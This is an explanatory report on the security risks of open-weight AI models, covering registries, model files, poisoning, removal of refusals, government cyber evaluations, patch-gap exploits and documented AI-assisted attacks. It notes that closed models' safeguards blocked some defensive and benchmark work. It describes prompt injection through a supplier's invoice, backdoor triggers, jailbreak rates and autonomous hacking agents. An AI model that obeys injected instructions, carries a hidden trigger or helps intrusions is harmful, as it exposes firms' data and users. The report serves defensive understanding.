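# Security risks of open-weight and open-source AI tools: misuse, vulnerable code, data theft and poisoning

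## What are open-weight and open-source AI tools, and where are they exposed?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's models and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6.2, keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's app or programming interface.

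Customers of a closed AI service send text and get text back. The developer runs the servers, watches for misuse and can withdraw the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights has to supply everything else needed to run it, mostly with free software written by others. The security risks of open AI tools therefore come partly from what people can do with weights the developer no longer controls, and partly from flaws in the surrounding software.

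### Open weights and open source

Open source is a stricter standard than open weight, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To allow this, the developer has to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data, which the definition calls "data information".

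Data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it need not include the data itself. A developer who trained on private medical records, for example, could keep them private but would have to describe where they came from and how staff selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer would also have to list all public training data and all data obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it.

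Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes this data recipe. The data requirement comes from the AI definition, not the older ten-point definition for ordinary software that Mozilla prints beside the comparison. Fully open models exist outside the sixteen. Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

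The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence the Initiative has approved. That doesn't mean the models meet the Initiative's AI definition. The licence covers what users may do with the weights but provides no information about how they were produced.

Open-weight models are harder to check for tampering than open-source software. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and the training data, the obvious place to look, is usually missing. The Initiative argues that users without these materials may be unable to fully audit or secure what they run. It also points out that about 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, account for nearly half of all downloads. A fault in one of those 200 would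 therefore reach many users.

### Why a firm would choose an open model

A hypothetical accountancy firm with twenty staff wants an AI assistant that can answer questions about client files and draft letters, but it does not want to send those files to an outside company.

A firm can host an open-weight model privately, so that no data returns to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists both as benefits. It adds that the user pays only for computing, and that researchers can carry out safety studies that need direct access to the weights. The developer also cannot change or retire a model that the firm already holds, so a process that works this year will work next year. Government testers can run the models privately too. For CAISI's *Assessment of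 Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded the Chinese company's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai's service.

Price is another reason to use open models. Mozilla put the best open model three index points behind the leading closed one in September 2026, at 60% of the price. In its developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. When asked about obstacles, 27% named computing and infrastructure costs and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. So privacy draws people to open models and also worries them, which makes sense because the privacy of a privately hosted model depends on how the host runs it.

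The firm gives up some capability, though less than it would have a few years ago. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

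Other methods give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, counting an open model as caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. The average rose to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher. In April 2026, CAISI placed the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It later judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a closed model from December 2025. The figure of about three months is therefore both the most recent and the shortest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Both would make the true gap wider. In cyber capability, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven.

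The accountancy firm's gap would probably be larger than any of these. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, the model has 3 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it would need about three terabytes of memory, far more than a small office's hardware has. The firm will most likely pick a smaller model that fits on a single server or graphics processor. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of its index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below.

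### The parts of one deployment

The firm starts at a registry, a public site where developers publish models and users download them. On Hugging Face, each model sits in a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, every member of an organisation can contribute to its repositories, and administrators set roles to limit access. What the firm downloads therefore depends on how well strangers secure their accounts. Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone commits a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Scanning helps, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, cites research showing that malicious model files still reach popular sharing sites without being flagged.

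The weights come in a model file, and some file formats can carry malicious code. For years most developers used formats based on pickle, a Python method for saving objects. Loading a pickle file executes instructions stored in it, so a tampered file can run an attacker's code on the machine that opens it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the company's replacement, a simple format that stores weights and cannot execute code. The Australian guidance recommends non-executable formats like this one and finds that they rarely have significant downsides.

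Even if a model's weights file is safe, other files in its repository may not be. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a repository can include code that runs when the model loads. Someone who alters the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes, can change how the model receives dangerous strings. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, can modify a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Anyone may also publish an altered copy of the original developer's weights, and a firm with modest hardware has good reason to want a copy that a third party has compressed.

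Next the firm installs an inference server, such as Ollama or vLLM, which loads the model and answers requests to it. The PyTorch Foundation hosts both vLLM and PyTorch, the machine-learning library on which much of this software depends (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, 2026). The server also depends on smaller packages, whose maintainers can change the code that the firm will receive at its next update. The firm controls the server's settings, including who can reach it over the network, and some operators leave their servers open to the whole internet.

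The model does not yet have any information about the firm's clients. The firm can supply it through retrieval, in which software searches the client files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question, leaving the weights unchanged. It can also use fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. The firm's staff write some of this material, but outsiders write the rest, including emails from clients and invoices from suppliers. The firm may also add a ready-made dataset from the registry. This outside material is a risk because, as the Australian guidance warns, a model can treat a piece of data as an instruction.

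Finally, the accountancy firm makes the model an agent by letting it call tools that search the document store, update a spreadsheet or send an email. Many tools come from third parties, often through MCP servers (programs that offer tools to a model over a shared protocol) or as "skills" (packages that extend what an agent can do). *AgentFlow* (2026) treats these as a supply chain and argues that an inventory should list the components and also record which agent can invoke which tool and which resources each tool can access. These permissions matter because a model that can read every client file and send email can pass those files to a stranger, while one that can only produce text may give staff a wrong answer.

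*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes such an inventory, modelled on the parts lists that companies already keep for ordinary software. It adds weights and fine-tuning datasets, whose behaviour a version number cannot fully describe, as well as the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the agent's initial memory and the MCP servers. Open weights have a small advantage here, because a firm can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights on its disk and confirm that they match the published ones. A customer of a closed service has to rely on the provider's word about which version is answering. However, according to the Australian guidance, a matching hash does not rule out changes made before publication.

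If the firm chose a closed model, it would not need the registry, the model file or the inference server, but it would still be exposed through the packages, the client documents and the tools.

### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker may use the model as a tool. For example, a fraudster can download the same weights as the accountancy firm and have the model write convincing emails to the firm's clients. Securing the firm's server wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't involve it. The developer can do little either, since, as AISI observes, releasing the weights permanently removes its ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

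An attacker can also target a deployment from outside, often through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. For example, the firm's inference server might accept a specially built request and run a command hidden in it. Once public, such a flaw would usually get a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue of known flaws. The attacker's goal is often data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. A supplier's invoice might contain a line of text addressed to the model. If the agent reads that line as an instruction and emails the payroll file to an outside address, the attacker has exfiltrated data without logging in. Protection against outside attacks depends mostly on the firm's own patches, settings and permissions.

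Finally, an attacker can tamper with a component before the victim installs it. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through something they trust, such as a package, model, dataset or build tool. The component may contain ordinary malicious code, as with a doctored pickle file. In AI systems, tampering can also change how a model behaves, which is harder to see. One way to do this is data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to training data to change what the model learns. For example, if someone added records marking one supplier's inflated invoices as normal to a public bookkeeping dataset, a model trained on that dataset might learn to approve them.

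A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or condition, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored model might reliably catch suspicious invoices in all of a firm's tests but approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor with poisoned data. The Australian guidance also describes model poisoning, in which the attacker modifies the model itself. In both cases, patching the firm's server would not remove the backdoor, and a scanner that looks for malicious code would not detect it, because the backdoor is in the model's behaviour rather than in code.

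## What do open weights give someone who wants to build a harmful tool?

The developer of a closed model has several chances to stop a customer who wants help with malware. It trains the model to decline harmful requests, and it runs classifiers, smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers. Its staff monitor use for suspicious patterns and ban the accounts behind them. If someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past these safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness for every customer at once. It can also withdraw the model.

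Except for the training, these safeguards work only on traffic that passes through the developer's servers. A person who runs downloaded weights on a private machine sends no such traffic, so the developer has nothing to screen and no account to ban. The developer also cannot fix a jailbreak in copies it doesn't control, and taking down the download page does not affect copies people already have. Z.ai can still guard its own hosted service, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that protection is lost once someone runs the weights elsewhere.

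Many people will still rent an open model from a hosting company, because the largest models need hardware that few people own. A host can screen requests, and the French company Mistral has released a small open-weight classifier that would help. But an attacker can choose a host that doesn't screen.

### Do open models refuse harmful requests?

Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model. But the tendency to refuse is part of the same weights as the model's other abilities, and anyone who has the weights can change them. AISI concludes that refusal training is often easy to reverse.

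Attackers may not need to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model had up to 300 turns as an agent to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and it never refused.

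The likely reason is that the exploit tasks did not sound criminal. An engineer who wants to know how serious a flaw is might ask for an exploit, and that request can look identical to a criminal's, so refusing both would shut out defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

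SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found a starker contrast between open and closed models. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. This fits CAISI's results on exploit tasks but not its results on thirty openly malicious requests, which suggests that SaferAI's tasks, like the exploit tasks, resembled ordinary technical work. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI did not grade the answers for correctness, so the result doesn't show that they would have helped anyone cause harm.

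Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was no stricter. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a test by the security company Irregular supports their finding. The model, run from its official weights, refused none of Irregular's thirteen attack scenarios, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

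Some closed models also have weak safeguards, though their developers can repair them. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request.

### How capable are open models at cyberattacks?

The loss of safeguards matters more when the model is good at cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI published its first public measurement of how far open models trail closed ones in this area. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were candidates for the best open model at cyberattacks when they came out.

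The first part of the evaluation had 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

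GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. When AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack on its own. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with built-in flaws. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about twenty machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

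GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was new. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on both parts. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

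The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. For the price of one Opus run on the range, an attacker could run DeepSeek about seventy times, though extra runs are little use if the model always stalls at the same step.

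AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company network because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than results from the short tasks because it has few ranges. When a model stalls, the test doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated what they can do.

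### Why do estimates of the lag differ?

CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, judging its cyber ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, which makes the lag about four months. GLM-5.2 still trailed the best closed models of the time. On the full set of 41 ExploitBench flaws, it earned 21% of the available credit, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders.

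GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it as the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

In December 2026, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open model from Moonshot whose weights were released in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges. Martin (2026) reports the scores in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. Each successful attack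 by Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused nothing. Neither model broke into AISI's hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten.

| Evaluator and test | Open model | Level with | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step range | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
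| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 5 months |

Part of the spread comes from task length. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven on the long attack, so evaluators who rely on short tasks will tend to report a smaller lag.

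The lag between open and closed models also varies over time, because closed models improve in jumps. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps it has seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and GLM-5.3 four months later, but by these estimates both were still at the level closed models had reached before April. The lag therefore grew each month, until Kimi narrowed it again by matching a closed model from June.

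Scores also depend on whether evaluators test a model with its safeguards on. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that blocked requests would not count as failures. With safeguards on, a closed model can look weaker than it is or produce no score at all, as happened when SaferAI tested Opus 4.7.

Finally, a model may recognise the test material. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Comparing the altered code with the remembered original can reveal the flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily favour open ones, but it makes scores on public code a poor guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar software. It is also a reason for caution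 about Z.ai's own figures, including one that, taken alone, would suggest that there was no lag. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox, a browser that millions of people use. Firefox's source code is public, so when its developer, Mozilla, repairs a flaw, the repair appears in the code before users receive it in an update. During this interval, known as the patch gap, attackers can read the code, work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have it. Until recently, this took considerable expertise and time, so few attackers could do it.

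*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the researchers gave the model the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and all the information that was public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then gave no further help. Mozilla describes such fixes as routine improvements, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything except opening the page. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people signed in to websites.

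GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per version. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that neither the model nor any company hosting it, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work. They had described the task as a security exercise, but a real attacker could describe it the same way.

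The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A newcomer would have to pay for some of that preparation too.

The six successes are also not fully independent, because neighbouring versions probably shared many flaws. The versions were three main releases (156, 157 and 158) and one small update to each. To attack the most recent versions, the model needed both the published fixes and a separate, unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. Nobody has shown that the same approach works against Firefox 159, and Ament and colleagues expect such attacks to be harder now.

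Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that even with a working exploit, a hacker would still have to set up the malicious page, and Firefox users would have to visit it.

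Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox security fixes, and it built working exploits for eight of them. But Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, while anyone can download GLM-5.3. The two models' results are hard to compare directly because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch AI let GLM-5.3 choose among all the fixes available for each version.

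Keeping source code private may not protect software for long. Mythos Preview also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Epoch AI has not tried this with an open model but expects the threat to grow. It advises developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is still slower than the two days or less that GLM-5.3 took. According to Cornelißen, the researchers worry most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

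### What can a developer do before release?

A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, so any protection has to come earlier. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a comparison, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes. The company had noticed that its model got better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

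Moonshot then had the model write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version solved 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate from about one task in ten to about one in five, which would hardly hinder an attacker who can choose among several flaws.

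The figures come from Moonshot's own private test, so outsiders cannot check the size of the effect, but AISI's December results show that the released model is still very capable of cyberattacks. This may be because writing an exploit draws on the same skills as other programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better in fields such as biology, where the danger depends more on specialised facts that a developer can leave out without making the model worse at everything else.

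Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to push cyber ability beyond what already exists, and that closed models available for at least three months still outperform Kimi K3.1 Pro. It adds that open access also helps defenders, such as those who check old code that rarely gets a security review.

Someone with the weights can also get around filtering by fine-tuning the model on the missing material. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make attempts to restore a removed ability, or to remove the model's refusals, either fail or ruin the model for other uses. This is hard to guarantee, because attackers can work in private, try as many times as their resources allow and use methods that nobody had thought of when the model came out. If one of them succeeds, the developer cannot send out a fix. AISI thinks that no current approach can guarantee the safety of open-weight models, but that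 combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

The evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro don't show how well either model resists tampering. CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed. AISI did not need to modify Kimi because it refused nothing, so there were no refusals for tamper resistance to preserve.

A developer can also delay the release or give some users access first. Z.ai did both with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, and would give only selected security partners access in the meantime. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model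 once the weights were public.

Outside tests found no sign that the two-week delay strengthened the safeguards. Irregular, Anthropic and Epoch AI all tested GLM-5.3 in the two months after the weights came out, and its safeguards stopped few or none of their attempts. The delay gave the partners time to use the model to look for flaws before attackers had it, but two weeks is short when some devices wait months for an update.

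Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders more time. The company announced the model in April 2026, and according to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before an open model with similar abilities appeared. That head start lasted between four and five months. It existed because open models lag behind closed ones, so a developer whose own model is the best open one can create a similar head start only by holding back its weights for months. Defenders who find a flaw also still have to get the fix to users, and Epoch AI's experiment shows that this period is risky too.

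## Have attackers used open models, and how much difference has it made?

Attackers have used open models in real intrusions, and in the best-documented cases they used closed models alongside them. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, because a victim sees only the traffic that reaches its network. They can identify the model when the attacker leaves a server exposed, when malware contains the address of a model service, or when the developer of a closed model recognises the activity in its logs. Developers have no such logs when attackers run open models privately, so the known cases probably understate this use.

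### Early malware that called a model

In 2025, Google described the first malware its researchers had seen use a language model while running. Two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, used a model to write malicious scripts on demand instead of carrying finished ones, which gives antivirus software less to recognise. PROMPTFLUX used Google's closed model, Gemini, while PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service, so a host could still have seen and blocked its requests.

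A later malware family, HONESTCUE, went back to a closed model. Google found that it used Gemini to generate code that would download and run the next stage of an attack. Google also found that Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers claimed to offer an independent model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The claim suggests that criminals want a model nobody can monitor, but at the time the sellers could do business without one.

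### Open-source attack tools

By autumn 2026, most reports concerned agentic offensive frameworks, programs that turn a model into an agent for breaking into networks. A framework gives the model tools for tasks such as scanning a target and guessing passwords, then feeds back the results so the model can choose its next step. Many began as tools for penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its systems and find weak points. An open-source framework can run on a closed model, so investigators who find one in an attack can't tell from that alone whether the attacker used open weights.

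The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought one of these frameworks, CyberStrikeAI, in late September 2026 and withdrew it in November, after attackers had used it to automate intrusions. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the project had more than 1,300 forks, which are copies that other people control, and independent copies stayed online after ThreatBook deleted its own. ThreatBook now warns that these copies may be unsafe to use, but it cannot recall them, just as Z.ai cannot recall downloaded weights.

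The security company Kaspersky described a campaign that used CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After breaking in, the attackers used it to go from exploring the network to controlling the whole domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. The Hacker News doesn't name the model they connected to it, so it's unknown whether the model was open.

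Attackers have used another framework, ARTEX, more widely. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning that attackers had used it since at least August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. It was also reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The AI model used in these cases is also unknown.

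The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November, which Martin (2026) summarises in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a model through someone else's account, so a customer can use a closed model without signing up for it. The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

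The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did change the pace and persistence of attacks. An agent works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run at scale. For now it is also noisy, which makes it easy to detect. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

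### Attacks that combined open and closed models

The best evidence about which models attackers choose comes from a server that an attacker left exposed. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack to run from start to finish without a human. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the server held a system Google named exploit_agent. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Stolen data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, and comments in the code were in Russian.

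Epoch AI had tested the same technique on Firefox using GLM-5.3 alone. The operator of exploit_agent used several models, including leading models and locally hosted ones that were almost certainly open-weight, so it is hard to say how much the open models mattered. They may have written the exploits, or only sorted through code cheaply while a closed model did the difficult part.

Another attacker also combined open and closed models. Over a few weeks from 25 September, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost of tokens from DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code at about $5,000, or $50 per breach. Paying by the token suggests that the attacker used DeepSeek through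 a hosted service. If so, the host, like Anthropic, could have monitored the traffic and closed the account.

Forlini also describes an October attack on OpenCode, a coding platform, in which a hacker's agent got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and some people lost as much as $1,700. Forlini doesn't say which model the agent used.

| Case | Model used | Kind | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | closed | Google |
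| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen, through a hosted service | open | Google |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | closed | Google |
| Xanthorox | jailbroken commercial models | closed | Google |
| exploit_agent | several leading and local models | both | Otto |
| Attack on 1,200 websites | DeepSeek and Claude Code | both | Forlini |
| CyberStrikeAI campaign against education | not identified | unknown | The Hacker News |
| ARTEX attacks, including the European Commission | not identified | unknown | Martin |
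| OpenCode | not identified | unknown | Forlini |

### How much did the open models add?

An attacker's use of an open model doesn't show that releasing the model caused the harm. Without the release, the attacker might have carried out the same attack with a closed model, or managed only a slower, smaller or riskier one. Marginal risk is the harm that openness adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow, and estimating it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had released the weights.

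For PROMPTSTEAL, the marginal risk was probably close to zero, since PROMPTFLUX used the closed model Gemini for similar tasks. For the CyberStrikeAI campaign, the marginal risk depends on which model the attackers used, which is unknown. If they used a closed model through a resold account, open weights added no risk, although the open-source framework may have added a good deal.

The open model may have helped the attack on 1,200 websites mainly by being cheap. In AISI's tests, a full run on a simulated company network cost about seventy times as much with Anthropic's Opus models as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the attackers had spent all $5,000 on DeepSeek, a closed model at seventy times the price would have cost them about $350,000, or $3,500 per breach. This estimate is deliberately high, because part of the money actually went to Claude. A criminal might still pay $3,500 to get into a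 large manufacturer, but probably not a corner shop. Cheap models therefore add most to attacks on large numbers of small targets, and to attackers who can't afford to spend $350,000.

Attackers can also get a powerful model without paying for it. SecurityBrief reports a case from Google in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account with an exposed access token, switched on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware. Others take over model servers that their owners left open to the internet. These alternatives reduce the marginal risk of open weights, but they are less dependable than a downloaded model because a victim can notice the bill or a developer can ban the account.

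### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

The argument over marginal risk has centred on Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview. In April 2026, the company warned that once abilities like the model's spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

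Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in the autumn that these fears had been wrong. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public sign that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights, he wrote, there would have been clearly more incidents, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He added that it was now possible to test the prediction that open models would cripple the world's computer systems.

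A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". The affected software included the programming language PHP and the code-hosting system GitLab. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He accepted that he should have said what he meant by the world being "fine", and that the word might not suit the expensive change now forced on the software industry. He expected technology companies to have to work extra hard to keep people secure, but he did not expect public infrastructure to go down. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

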